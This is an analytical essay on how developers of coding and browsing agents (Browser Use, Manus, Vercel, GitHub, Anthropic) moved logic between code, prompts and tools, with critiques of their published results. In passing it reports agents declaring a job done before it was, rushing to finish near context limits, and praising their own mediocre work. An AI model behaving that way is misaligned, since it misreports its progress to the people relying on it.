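Coding agents have several places for such text. Project instructions go into files named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the agent loads at the start. A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of task. The program first gives the model only a short description of each skill, then adds the full text when the model requests it. A skill for fixing bugs might tell the model to reproduce the fault, write a test, change the code and run every test. These steps would be four nodes in a graph, but as a skill they add nothing to the harness's line count, even though a team may rely on them every day.

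Codex's prompts have become even more separate from its code. In January, Bolin described them as files shipped with the program. By July, Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI's server supplied them, with a bundled copy as a fallback. OpenAI can therefore change how the agent behaves without changing the program on the user's computer.

Developers also delete prompt text as models change. Codex's prompt for GPT-5.2 included an instruction not to commit code (record its changes in the project's history) unless asked, but the prompt for the GPT-5.6 models doesn't mention commits. Barbaste and colleagues think that newer models have absorbed such rules. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and OpenAI may instead have decided to trust the model more.

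Only code can enforce a rule, so instructions to the model can't replace it. The coding agent OpenCode tells the model that its `edit` tool will return an error if the model hasn't read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues looked for the code that checks this and found none. In Hermes, another agent in their study, the program makes the model continue if it has changed code and tries to finish without fresh evidence that the change works. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* likewise says that companies that write their standards into `CLAUDE.md` "have documented an intention", while settings that administrators control can impose a limit.

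Moving a rule into the prompt also adds to the cost of every call, because the model has to process the text each time, even if caching makes most of that cheap. Replacing 50 lines of code with a page of instructions shortens the program but lengthens the prompt. Zechner would count that as a loss, since he cares more about what goes into the model's context than about the length of the program.

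## Browser Use, Open Deep Research and Manus rebuild their agents

Zechner wrote Pi from scratch, but the developers of Browser Use, the research agent Open Deep Research and the general-purpose agent Manus each rebuilt a working agent more than once. They say they did so because code that helped one generation of models hindered the next, or because they found a better way to manage the model's context.

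### Browser Use hands over the browser

On 16 January 2026, Browser Use published an account by Zunic, its co-founder and chief technology officer, of how it rewrote its agent. The old agent wrapped a model in a complicated message manager and thousands of lines of other abstractions. It worked, but that code got in the way of every experiment, which Zunic blames on the developers rather than the model. Before starting again, the team reverse-engineered Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI to find out how little an agent needs.

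The old tools only let the model click, type and scroll, so it couldn't handle pages that needed something else. Zunic thinks most agent frameworks fail because their set of actions is incomplete. The new agent can send any instruction in the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), the interface that developers' tools use to inspect and control Chrome. It can also use the functions Chrome offers to browser extensions, which cover some things CDP does badly, such as finding the active window. When one approach fails, the model can usually find another.

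The team adds restrictions after it has seen what the agent does. Zunic gives an example in *What Happens When You Give your Agent Maximum Freedom*, a post from March 2026. The system prompt told the agent to fetch web data in parallel, but it went through 249 countries one at a time because most of the Python code in its training data works that way. The team then added a check that inspects the agent's code and returns an error explaining what to do instead. Zunic says the agent now fixes its code every time.

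In January, Zunic wrote that models "don't need your guardrails", but the March post describes a guardrail that worked where an instruction had failed. The two posts are easier to reconcile if the January objection was to guardrails that developers write before they have seen a problem. Zunic also favors allowing some unexpected behavior. The agent kept trying to use the browser to open files it had made, apparently to check its own work, and Zunic recommends making that safe instead of blocking it.

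### Repairs to the loop

The plain loop also had problems. Agents stopped too early, which led to the "done" tool, and old web pages piled up in their history. Each time the agent looks at the browser, it gets the page's structure, a screenshot and a numbered list of elements, which together take up 50 KB or more. After 20 looks, the history holds about a megabyte. The model strays from its task and tries to use elements that no longer exist, and eventually the run exceeds the context window and crashes.

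Zunic's solution is to let developers mark a tool's output as temporary. In the post's example, the program keeps the last three snapshots and deletes older ones, so they never take up much more than 150 KB. Deleting them also invalidates part of the cached history, which makes the next call cost more, but Zunic considers that a good trade. SWE-agent did nearly the same thing in 2024, when it shortened all but the last five command outputs. The rule is sensible, but it relies on a hand-written assumption about what the model needs, and an agent comparing prices across ten shops might still need the first page after it has been deleted.

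The other repairs, such as retries and compaction, are operational code that Zunic calls "solved problems". *Everything I Got Wrong in the Last 4,000 Commits* (Cundric, 2026) suggests that such code can still be difficult. Cundric, the company's first engineer, found that every model call was opening a new pool of network connections that never closed, and needed seven commits in one day to deal with the leaks.

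A worse bug came from the small virtual machines that run the agents, which the company suspends between queries. When a machine resumed, its connections were dead, but the program didn't detect this. Cundric's first fix crashed the sandbox. The second relied on a timer, but the clock had stopped during the suspension, so dead connections looked new. In the end Cundric had the program create a new client for every query. Much of Cundric's list is about billing and deployment problems that would affect any online service, but a dead connection can end an agent's run however good the model is.

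### What Browser Use measured

Zunic's January post gives no success rates, costs or running times for either agent. The omission matters because Browser Use had recently seen large gains from changing the model. In November 2025, it compared GPT-4o with its own model, BU 1.0, apparently using the same version of its library. With BU 1.0, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 82.0%, the average task time fell from 123 seconds to 33.4, and the cost fell from 39.2 cents to 1.9.

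The company later reported a score of 97% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on real websites. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller attributes the largest improvement to adding Python to an agent whose tools had mostly been actions like click and type. This supports Zunic's view that models do well with general tools they know from training. The rest of the improvement came from fixing "hundreds of edge cases", which is hard to reconcile with Zunic's rule that the less you build, the more it works. The company also built the program that judged the answers, so its score is only roughly comparable with other companies' scores.

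Specialized tools can also help browser agents. The browser agent in *WebChallenger* has ready-made sequences for common jobs such as filling in forms, and the paper reports that harness design alone can more than double performance.

Zunic argues against frameworks, but ends the post by announcing agent-sdk, an open-source package for building agents, and calls the new Browser Use agent "a minimal agent framework". Zunic suggests, though, that readers would do better to give the post to Claude Code and have it write their own version.

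By April, Zunic thought even the new agent had too much code. The company had written services to watch for ten ways a Chrome tab can crash, but he thought the model could read the error and reconnect. The replacement, Browser Harness, has four files and about 600 lines, and the agent can edit its own helper functions. When the developers forgot to include a function for uploading files, the agent wrote one in the middle of a task. It then hit a size limit of about 10 MB and switched to uploading in pieces.

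Zunic offered a Mac Mini to the first person to find a task the harness couldn't do, apart from CAPTCHAs and two-factor logins. The offer shows confidence but doesn't measure how well the harness works. The 600 lines also leave out the agent itself. Users install Browser Harness in Claude Code or Codex, which supply the loop, the file-editing tools and the compaction, so it depends on at least half a million lines of other people's code.

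Browser Use's main open-source library changed more slowly. According to Browser Use, version 0.13, released in 2026, included a beta agent in the new style.

### Open Deep Research goes from workflow to agents

Open Deep Research searches the web and writes a report on whatever the user asks. It shows control moving from code to the model more clearly than Browser Use does, because Lance Martin (2025), who built it at LangChain, explains what chose the steps in each version.

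Martin had been frustrated by agents in 2023, when models called tools unreliably and context windows were small. The first version, released in late 2024, was therefore an orchestrator-worker workflow. One model call turned the request into a list of sections, workers researched and wrote them all at the same time, and code joined the results. The parallel work made it fast, and avoiding tool calls made it more reliable.

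Within a few months, models had become much better at calling tools, and the same decisions began to limit the program. It couldn't use the growing number of tools available through MCP. It divided every request into sections, though checking whether a claim is true, for example, may require following a single trail of sources. The sections also fitted together badly because the workers wrote them separately.

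| Version | How it plans the research | Who writes | Result, according to Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow, late 2024 | One model call lists the sections, and code does the rest | Parallel workers, one section each | Rigid, and often disjointed |
| First rebuild | Agents with tools plan as they go | Sub-agents, one section each | Flexible, but still disjointed |
| Second rebuild, by July 2025 | Agents with tools plan as they go | One model call at the end | 43.5 on DeepResearch Bench |

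Martin regards the first rebuild as a common mistake, in which a developer adopts a new method but keeps part of the old structure. But the second rebuild made the reports more coherent by moving the writing to a fixed step at the end, not by giving the model more control. The 2024 workflow could have done the same, with workers gathering material in parallel and one call writing the whole report. The switch to agents made the research more flexible and gave access to more tools.

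The finished design still has plenty of workflow code. LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) describes three phases that always run in the same order:

1. **Scope.** A model asks the user for any missing details, then condenses the conversation into a research brief.
2. **Research.** A supervisor agent decides whether to split the brief into topics and gives each topic to a sub-agent, which searches in a model loop. An extra model call cleans up each sub-agent's findings. The supervisor can start more sub-agents if it finds gaps.
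3. **Write.** One model call writes the report from the brief and the findings.

LangChain also tried a single agent, but found that its answers got worse when a request covered several topics. When asked to compare how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind approach AI safety, the agent searched for all three at once and had to keep three lines of research in the same context. It also tended to search less on each topic before finishing. LangChain gives no figures for this, but it chose a more elaborate design over the simpler loop.

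Cost was another reason to change the simple loop. In Latent Space's *Context Engineering for Agents* (2025), Martin recalls that a naive version used 500,000 tokens and cost $1 to $2 a run. The figure in the Chroma interview four months later was about $3. Either amount was too expensive for a standalone search, and much of the later design is meant to keep raw web pages out of the supervisor's context.

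*DeepResearch Bench* describes its benchmark as 100 PhD-level research tasks in 22 fields. Open Deep Research's score of 43.5 put it in the top ten, a respectable result for a small open-source project. But Martin gives no scores for the two earlier versions, so we can't tell how much either rebuild improved the score. LangChain keeps the code for both in a "legacy" folder, so anyone willing to pay for the tokens could run all three versions on the same model. The ranking soon went out of date. Sun (2026) reports in *Lessons from building the best Deep Research* that Onyx, another open-source system, took first place in February 2026.

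Martin still uses LangGraph after these changes, for features such as checkpoints, but sticks to nodes and edges because they are easy to rearrange. *Building Deep Research*, by the search company Tavily, says the team similarly abandoned a sophisticated first design for its own research agent and rebuilt the system from scratch.

### Manus keeps rebuilding

Manus runs tasks such as research and document review on a virtual computer. Its developers decided at the start to use other companies' models instead of training their own. Ji (2025) explains in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that an earlier startup had trained its own language models, which became irrelevant when GPT-3 and similar models came out. The Manus team wanted a product that would improve whenever the models did.

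By July 2025 the team had rebuilt its framework four times, each time after finding a better way to manage the model's context. Ji describes only one version and gives no results for any of them. In that version, the model already chooses its actions in a loop, and most of Ji's advice concerns the code around the loop.

Caching shaped much of Manus's design. A typical task takes about 50 tool calls, and Manus reads about 100 tokens for each one it writes. With Claude Sonnet, reading a million tokens cost $3 at the time, or 30 cents if they were cached. If the history averages 50,000 tokens over those 50 calls, the model reads 2.5 million tokens, which costs $7.50 without caching and could cost less than a dollar with it. Manus therefore avoids editing earlier messages and keeps the time of day out of the start of the prompt.

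The same concern affects how Manus limits its tools. The team tried loading tools only when the agent needed them, but this invalidated the cache and confused the model when its history mentioned tools that were no longer defined. Now every definition stays in the prompt, and a state machine (code that tracks which stage the agent has reached) controls which tools the model can pick. The state machine either blocks certain words while the model writes its reply or supplies the start of the tool call. All the browser tools have names beginning with `browser_`, so supplying that prefix restricts the model to those tools.

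This gives Manus the kind of control that Octomind wanted in 2024, without invalidating the cache. Code therefore still partly determines the next step. For instance, when a user sends a new message, the program makes the model reply before taking any other action.

Manus kept several other habits through the rebuilds:

- The agent stores long material in files. The program may drop a web page from the context if it keeps the address, so the agent can fetch the page again.
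- On complicated tasks, the agent writes a to-do list and keeps updating it, which puts the goal back at the end of the context where the model is more likely to take it into account.
- Failed actions stay in the history, since a model that can see its mistake is less likely to repeat it.
- The program slightly varies the wording and layout of the history. Without this, an agent reviewing 20 résumés can fall into a rhythm and treat them all alike.

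Browser Use deletes old snapshots because it considers them noise, while Ji, at Manus, argues that nobody can predict which observation will matter ten steps later. The two companies may differ because their agents do different tasks, but neither has published a test of its rule.

Manus's state machine, file-based memory and deliberate variation in the prompt add up to a fair amount of structure, even though its website carries the slogan "Less structure, more intelligence". The agent does use fewer than 20 tools, according to Martin in the Chroma interview. ZenML's *Context Engineering for Production AI Agents at Scale* (2025) counts five major refactors since Manus launched in March 2025. A December follow-up by another writer, also called *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025), reports changes to how Manus handles context, tools and multiple agents.

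### The bitter lesson

Zunic and Martin both justify their rebuilds with *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In chess, programs built on massive search defeated the world champion while most researchers were still trying to encode human understanding of the game. He finds that in Go, speech recognition and computer vision too, built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but progress then levels off until a breakthrough comes from scaling up search or learning.

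Zunic calls agent frameworks the latest instance of this mistake. Martin takes a milder version from Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI, who advises researchers to add the structure that current computing power and data require, and remove it later. Ji uses the phrase "bitter lesson" only for the failed startup models, but similarly concludes that a product shouldn't be tied to today's models.

This argument has a gap. Sutton compares ways of building the part of a system that solves the problem. When a team deletes its workflow code, the model's weights stay the same, so no additional learning takes place. A chess program based on search got stronger with every faster computer, but an agent mostly gets stronger when somebody trains a better model, and a workflow that calls that model can then get stronger too. OpenAI used Agentless, a fixed workflow, to demonstrate both GPT-4o and o1.

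The best reply is that a workflow limits how much an agent gains from a better model. A better model could have written better section lists for Martin's first version, but it couldn't have decided that a question didn't need sections. A loop also lets the model spend more computation on a hard task. ReAct gained nothing from running past seven steps, whereas Manus averages about 50 tool calls. A graph with four nodes has no way to use that many. This is at least close to what Sutton meant by methods that scale.

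Another reply draws on Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, in which Josh Tobin of OpenAI argues that a system trained directly for the result will beat one that combines models trained for other things. A team that rents a model can't do this training, but the model's developer may already have trained it to use tools in a loop, in which case running it in a similar loop makes better use of that training. If this is right, simple loops should do best on work that resembles the model's training tasks, such as coding and browsing, and should have less of an advantage on a company's unusual internal procedures.

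Neither reply covers all the code around an agent. Sutton objects to building in "how we think we think". Martin's rule that every report should start as a list of sections fits that description, and so do many planning steps. The shop's seven-day refund rule doesn't, because it is the shop's decision, not a theory about reasoning. A better model may follow the rule more reliably, but it can't use more computation to work out what the shop ought to allow. The same goes for saved state, permissions and retries.

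Zunic handles this by classing necessary code as operations, separate from the agent. That is reasonable for retries, but it makes the general rule hard to test, since any code that turns out to be useful can be classed as operations. Deleting old snapshots is a borderline case, because a model that could cope with a megabyte of stale web pages wouldn't need it.

It is also debatable whether a language model counts as a general method in Sutton's argument. According to Daily Tech Feed's podcast notes, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton now argues that models that stop learning after release have the same kind of limitation as the old knowledge-based systems.

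Even if the analogy holds, a team needn't start with a bare loop. Sutton agrees that built-in knowledge works at first, and a company may need its product to work this year. Martin's 2024 workflow was a reasonable response to models that couldn't call tools reliably, and Martin's only regret about the timing is being slow to reconsider once they could. Teams should therefore write down which model weakness each piece of code makes up for, keep that code easy to remove, and try removing it when a new model arrives.

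## Vercel cuts its data agent from 17 tools to 2

In December 2025, Vercel published scores comparing the old and new versions of d0, an internal agent that answers questions about the company's data, after removing nearly all of its tools. The new version got all five test questions right, while the old one got four, and it took less than a third of the time. Browser Use, LangChain and Manus published no scores comparing their old and rebuilt agents.

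Employees ask d0 questions in Slack. The agent writes a SQL query and runs it on Vercel's data warehouse. AI Council's *We Solved Agent Building*, a notice for a conference talk, reports that d0 handles more than 1,200 requests a day.

### The old agent and the new one

Much of the difficulty is knowing what the data means. A company may have several tables that mention revenue, only some of which leave out refunds. Vercel records this knowledge in a semantic layer, a set of text files that define each metric and explain how the tables join.

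In the old version, the model saw the semantic layer only through tools the team had written. Qu, in *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools*, explains that the engineers expected the model to get lost in complicated data, join tables wrongly or invent table names. They wrote code to pick out the relevant definitions and check the model's work, and they had to readjust it with every new model. Going by their names, the 17 tools did four jobs:

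| Job | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Find definitions | `LoadCatalog`, `SearchCatalog`, `SearchSchema`, `LoadEntityDetails`, `GetEntityJoins`, `JoinPathFinder`, `RecallContext` | `ExecuteCommand` |
| Plan | `ClarifyIntent`, `GenerateAnalysisPlan`, `FinalizeQueryPlan`, `FinalizeNoData` | None |
| Check and run the query | `SyntaxValidator`, `FinalizeBuild`, `ExecuteSQL` | `ExecuteSQL` |
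| Present the answer | `FormatResults`, `VisualizeData`, `ExplainResults` | None |

The new version copies the files into a sandbox, where the model explores them with ordinary shell commands. Vercel's *OSS Data Analyst Agent*, an open-source agent with the same design, can answer questions such as how many companies are in the technology industry. Its work might look like this:

```
cat semantic/catalog.yml              # what data is there?
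cat semantic/entities/companies.yml   # which table and columns?
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM companies WHERE industry = 'Technology';
```

The first two lines go to the shell tool and the last to the SQL tool. Qu describes the new d0 as an agent with a single tool, bash, but the published code also keeps `ExecuteSQL`.

Vercel's before and after code listings both use the loop class `ToolLoopAgent` and the model Claude Opus 4.5. The model therefore already chose the next step before the change, so Vercel reduced the number of tools but did not introduce a model loop. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) suggests that a newer model may explain part of the improvement, but the listings don't support that.

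The old agent may still have followed a set order. Qu calls it "multi-phase" in a remark in PromptLayer's *Get out of the model's way*, and names like `FinalizeQueryPlan` suggest that some tools marked the end of a phase. If the prompt told the model to go through the phases in order, Vercel removed a procedure as well as tools. The listings leave the instructions blank in both versions, so they don't show whether it did. Vercel also advertises a talk that describes the old design as having a separate function for every metric. That doesn't match the 17 tools, so d0 may have had more than two versions.

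### Results on five questions

Vercel ran both versions on what it considered five representative questions:

| | 17 tools | 2 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average steps | About 12 | About 7 |
| Average tokens | About 102,000 | About 61,000 |

The improvement from 80% to 100% is a difference of one question and is not statistically significant, although ZenML says it is. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, starts by assuming that the two versions are equally good. In that case, the one failure in ten attempts had a 50% chance of falling to either version. The test adds up the probabilities of all results no more likely than the one observed. Both possibilities qualify here, so the two-sided p-value is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, the highest possible.

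Confidence intervals lead to the same conclusion. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 48% to 100% for five successes out of five, and from about 28% to over 99% for four out of five. The 48% is the rate *r* at which five straight successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, so *r*⁵ = 0.025 and *r* ≈ 0.48. If Vercel had found the same success rates on 30 questions, with 24 correct against 30, the p-value would have been about 0.02.

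The time and token figures are more informative because each run yields a quantity, not just a pass or fail. One bad run accounts for a lot of the difference in time, though. The old agent spent 724 seconds and 145,463 tokens on its worst question and still failed, while the new one answered it in 141 seconds with 67,483 tokens. If that question was one of the five, the old agent averaged about 163 seconds on the other four and the new one about 62. The new agent was still 2.6 times as fast on those four and used about 35% fewer tokens.

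Some of Vercel's numbers are inconsistent. Qu says the worst run took 100 steps, but five runs averaging 12 steps total only 60. A fall from 102,000 tokens to 61,000 is 40%, not the 37% Vercel reports. Neither discrepancy reverses the result, and a reduction in tokens is plausible because an agent that takes fewer steps resends its history fewer times. But the size of the reduction is uncertain. Even if the new agent was faster on all five questions, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.06.

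### What the two tools depend on

Vercel says the change worked only because its semantic layer was already good documentation. Qu expects a company with old naming conventions and undocumented joins to get wrong queries faster. A team that copies the design may therefore have to use the time it saves on tools to document what its data means.

OpenAI's data agent needs much more help than Vercel's to find the right table. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, agree with Vercel on two points. Overlapping tools confused their agent, so they consolidated some, and detailed instructions often led it to take the wrong approach. But OpenAI has 70,000 datasets, many nearly alike, so every day a program combines past queries, experts' notes and descriptions that Codex derives from the code behind each table. It stores the result as embeddings, lists of numbers that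 represent meaning, and retrieves only the relevant entries for each question.

The agent also saves users' corrections for later questions. In the one example given, it finished in 82 seconds with this memory, but was still working after more than 22 minutes without it. Xu and colleagues publish no scores from before and after they cut the tools. Still, the example shows why a company with that much data might keep the kind of retrieval code Vercel deleted.

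The short listing for d0 also leaves out much of the software. According to ZenML's *Building and Operating Production AI Agents at Scale*, Vercel's platform supplies durable orchestration and monitoring for its agents. The agent has read-only access to the warehouse. Vercel's *eve Data Analyst*, a template for a similar agent, runs each query as a single read-only statement with a time limit. The database first estimates the query's cost, and the user must approve an expensive query before it runs. These limits are in the program, like a date check inside the refund shop's `issue_refund`.

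Vercel has a commercial interest in the story because it sells the products d0 uses, including the sandbox that runs its commands and the gateway that handles its model calls. The post ends by inviting readers to deploy their own agent on Vercel.

### Braintrust tests bash against SQL

Vercel soon applied the idea more widely. Its *How to build agents with filesystems and bash* reports that the company replaced most of the custom tools in its internal agents with a file tool and a bash tool. The cost of running an agent that summarizes sales calls fell from about $1.00 to $0.25 a call. Vercel argues that training on code has taught models to navigate files, so developers should put other kinds of data into files too.

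Vercel then invited Ankur Goyal of Braintrust to test whether bash was all an agent needed. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Goyal (2026) gave three agents the same questions about a collection of GitHub issues and pull requests. Some were simple counts, such as how many open issues mention security. Others required matching records, such as finding bug reports that a later pull request claimed to fix. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper than d0's model.

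| Agent | How it reached the data | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Database queries | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Bash | Shell commands on JSON files | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| File tools | Searching and reading files, with no shell | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

The bash agent used the shell well and wrote elaborate chains of commands, but still got nearly half the questions wrong. A database can count matching issues in one query, while an agent with files has to search tens of thousands of files, and whatever its commands print goes into the context.

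When Braintrust and Vercel looked into the failures, they found that several were the test's fault:

- Vercel's shell tool, just-bash, was slow with 68,000 files. Commands that should have taken milliseconds hit a ten-second limit, which helps explain the 401 seconds.
- The bash agent's prompt didn't describe the structure of the JSON files. Adding a description and some example commands helped, but not enough to close the gap.
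- Five questions were ambiguous or had faulty expected answers, and the scoring program sometimes penalized the bash agent for finding valid results that the answer key had missed.
- A bug in loading the data caused errors of one in some counts.

The faulty answer key also casts doubt on the SQL agent's perfect score. An agent that answered every question correctly should have lost marks wherever the key was wrong. The SQL agent lost none, perhaps because the key came from similar queries on the same database.

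Vercel submitted the corrections to the questions. It had an obvious interest in a better score for bash, but the errors were real and the test code is public. Goyal reports that the gap narrowed significantly after the fixes. The scores in the table are from before the fixes, so people who cite 52.7% as the accuracy of bash are using a result that its author found to be flawed.

Goyal then gave one agent both bash and the database. It ran an SQL query and checked the answer by searching the files. This agent consistently scored 100%, while the agent with only SQL occasionally made mistakes. But the checking roughly doubled the number of tokens used.

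These results fit Vercel's account of d0 quite well. d0 uses bash to read the documentation and SQL to query the data, whereas Braintrust's bash agent had to search the data with text commands. SWE-bench runs models with only bash, but its tasks concern code, which is already in files. The new d0 most resembles Braintrust's combined agent, but d0's files contain definitions and not the data itself, so it can't check a revenue figure by searching them. Braintrust's 100% therefore doesn't carry over to d0.

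### GitHub Copilot hides tools instead of deleting them

GitHub (2025) announced a similar cut to its coding assistant, Copilot, a few weeks before Vercel's post. In the code editor VS Code, Copilot's chat agent had about 40 built-in tools, and users could add hundreds more through MCP. With the full built-in set, the agent ignored instructions, misused tools and called ones it didn't need. GitHub cut the default set to 13 tools, which handle tasks such as reading and editing files, searching and using the terminal.

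GitHub's evidence is better than Vercel's. GitHub measured gains of 2 to 5 percentage points with both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. On Verified, that would be 10 to 25 more tasks out of 500. GitHub also ran a live A/B test in which only some users got the smaller set of tools. With it, the first word arrived 190 milliseconds sooner and responses finished 400 milliseconds sooner on average. The live test measured speed, so only the benchmarks support the claim that Copilot got better at the work.

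The other built-in tools are still available. GitHub sorted them into four groups, for notebooks, web pages, the editor's workspace and testing. Each group appears to the model as one "virtual tool" that it can open like a folder.

For the much larger number of MCP tools, GitHub had to add machinery. A program computes an embedding for each tool and measures how similar two of them are by the cosine of the angle between them:

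cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The closer this number is to 1, the more similar the tools are. The program groups similar tools, and a model writes a summary of each group. When a user makes a request, the program compares it with the tools in the same way and immediately shows the model the best matches. Without these matches, if someone asked Copilot to fix a bug and merge the fix, the model might open the search, documentation and local Git groups before finding the merge tool in the GitHub group.

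In GitHub's benchmarks, the tool the model needed was already visible 94.5% of the time with this method, 87.5% when a model picked the tools, and 69.0% with a fixed list. In live use, it was visible 72% of the time in the preview version of VS Code, which used this method, and 19% in the standard version, which used the old one. People choose to install the preview, so that comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned users.

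Vercel deleted its retrieval code while GitHub wrote more, but their agents have different jobs. A few shell commands can replace d0's lookup tools because those tools only found text in files. Copilot's users bring tools that do things `grep` can't, such as merging a branch on GitHub, so GitHub can shorten the list the model sees but can't remove the tools. By June 2026, Copilot also let the model do some of the searching. Visual Studio Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a tool search, like the one Anthropic recommends, that loads a tool's full definition only when the model looks it up.

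Another GitHub experiment raises a question about d0. Copilot's code reviewer had its own four tools for listing, searching and reading files, which often returned extra surrounding code because earlier models needed it. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* reports that after the team replaced them with the general `grep`, `glob` and `view`, reviews cost more and caught fewer problems. The new tools' instructions suited an assistant exploring a whole project, so the agent kept reading more files than it needed.

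The team kept the new tools, although the agent had done worse with them, and rewrote its instructions. The new instructions told it to start from the proposed change, search for specific evidence and read only the relevant lines. In production, the average review then cost about 20% less than with the old setup, with no sign of lower quality. Changed instructions may also explain some of d0's improvement, because the old version relied on heavy prompt engineering and Vercel doesn't report how each version performed with the other's prompt.

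GitHub's team also tried the approach from its new instructions in Copilot's command-line assistant but saw no comparable gain. That assistant handles broader tasks and often has no proposed change to start from.

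## Anthropic removes parts of a long-running coding harness one at a time

Vercel removed nearly all of d0's old tools at once, so it can't tell from its scores which removals helped. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a slower approach, in which Anthropic removed parts of a harness one at a time and looked at the result. The harness builds whole web applications over several hours and grew out of an earlier one that Anthropic described in November 2025. Between them, the two harnesses ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and each new model led Anthropic to drop something.

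### Fresh sessions for a model that stopped early

Building an application can take far more work than fits in one context window. Anthropic's November article, *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, reports that compaction alone didn't solve this. When Anthropic asked for something as broad as a copy of its claude.ai website, the agent tried to build everything at once. It often ran out of context in the middle of a feature, leaving the next session to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent would see how much already worked and declare the job done.

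Anthropic's solution was to divide the work into sessions. In the first, an initializer agent wrote a startup script, a progress log and a list of features, all marked as failing. The claude.ai copy had more than 200 of them. Every later session began with an empty context and followed a routine that Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, describe roughly like this:

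1. Read the progress log, start the application and check that it still works.
2. Choose one feature that doesn't pass yet.
3. Build it and try it out in a browser.
4. If it works, save the code and mark the feature as passing.
5. Stop, and let a new session take the next feature.

The empty context also dealt with a fault that Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Sonnet 4.5 would start wrapping up its work when it estimated that it was near its context limit. After compaction, the same agent carries on and may still rush. A context reset clears the window and starts a new agent, whose only record of the earlier work is the last agent's handoff files. Resets take extra code, tokens and time, and the new agent may lack information that the files leave out.

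Kellogg (2025) reports in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* that another company, Cognition, had to rewrite its coding agent, Devin, partly because Sonnet 4.5 kept track of its own context length and summarized aggressively near the end. Cognition said the rebuilt Devin was twice as fast and did 12% better on its internal tests. The newer model created work for the people maintaining the harness, so a new release won't necessarily make code unnecessary.

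When Anthropic ran its harness with Opus 4.5, the rushing was gone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" by then. Only the model had changed, so this is a cleaner comparison than most practitioners offer. But Anthropic doesn't report how often either model stopped early, and its accounts don't quite match. Rajasekaran writes that Opus 4.5 "largely" removed the behavior. In their talk, Prabaker attributed context anxiety to Opus 4.5 and said it disappeared with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's written accounts agree that the change came with Opus 4.5, so the talk is probably mistaken. Still, anyone deciding whether to delete resets would do better to check whether their own agent stops early than to rely on the model's name.

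Opus 4.5 still needed other parts of the old design. The November article reports that Opus 4.5 fell short with compaction alone because it took on too much at once. The feature list addressed that problem and remained useful when the resets became unnecessary.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

Rajasekaran's harness, published in March 2026, ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. It was also meant to fix a problem the earlier harness had not addressed. Rajasekaran found that agents asked to judge their own work praised it even when it was obviously mediocre. A separate evaluator was also lenient, since it too was a language model, but making it strict was much easier than making an agent strict about its own work.

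The first trial was on web design. An evaluator opened each page in a browser, scored it for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique for the generator to act on. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take four hours. In one run, the generator spent nine rounds refining a dark landing page for a Dutch art museum. In the tenth, it discarded the page and built a three-dimensional gallery with rooms that visitors enter through doorways.

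More rounds didn't always help, and Rajasekaran often preferred a middle version to the last one. Even the first drafts were noticeably better than pages made with no guidance. The generator's prompt included the grading criteria, so some of the improvement came from those few paragraphs and not from the second agent.

For complete applications, Rajasekaran used three agents:

- The **planner** expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It stayed away from technical details, because a mistake there would have spread through the whole build.
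- The **generator** wrote the code in sprints, a term software teams use for short periods of work with a fixed goal. It took one feature at a time.
- The **evaluator** used Playwright, a tool for operating a web browser from code, to click through the running application as a user would. It also tested the server and the database. If the work fell below a threshold on any of four criteria, the sprint failed and the generator had to fix it.

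The specification was too general to test against, so each sprint began with a contract. The generator proposed what it would build and how to check that it worked. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed, before the generator wrote any code. One contract for a game's level editor had 27 criteria. One criterion was that a user could fill a rectangle with tiles by dragging the mouse. When the evaluator tried this, the tool placed tiles only where the drag started and ended.

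This design mixes workflow code and model loops. The planning, contract, building and testing stages always came in the same order, but within each stage an agent chose its own steps. The last two stages resemble the evaluator-optimizer workflow in Anthropic's 2024 guide.

### The game maker

Rajasekaran compared the harness with a single agent by asking both to build a program for making retro video games. The program needed a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that move around in a game), character behaviors and a mode for playing the finished game. Both used Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took six hours and cost $200.

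The single agent's program looked plausible when it opened, but the layout wasted space and the interface didn't guide the user to create sprites and characters before filling a level. The serious fault was in play mode, where characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls because the code connecting them to the running game was broken.

The planner had turned the same request into 16 features over ten sprints, so the harness attempted far more. Its program had a better sprite editor, sound, and an assistant that could generate parts of a game from a description. The order of work was still unclear to the user. The game was playable, but a character that jumped onto a platform overlapped it, and Rajasekaran got stuck behind a wall too high to jump over.

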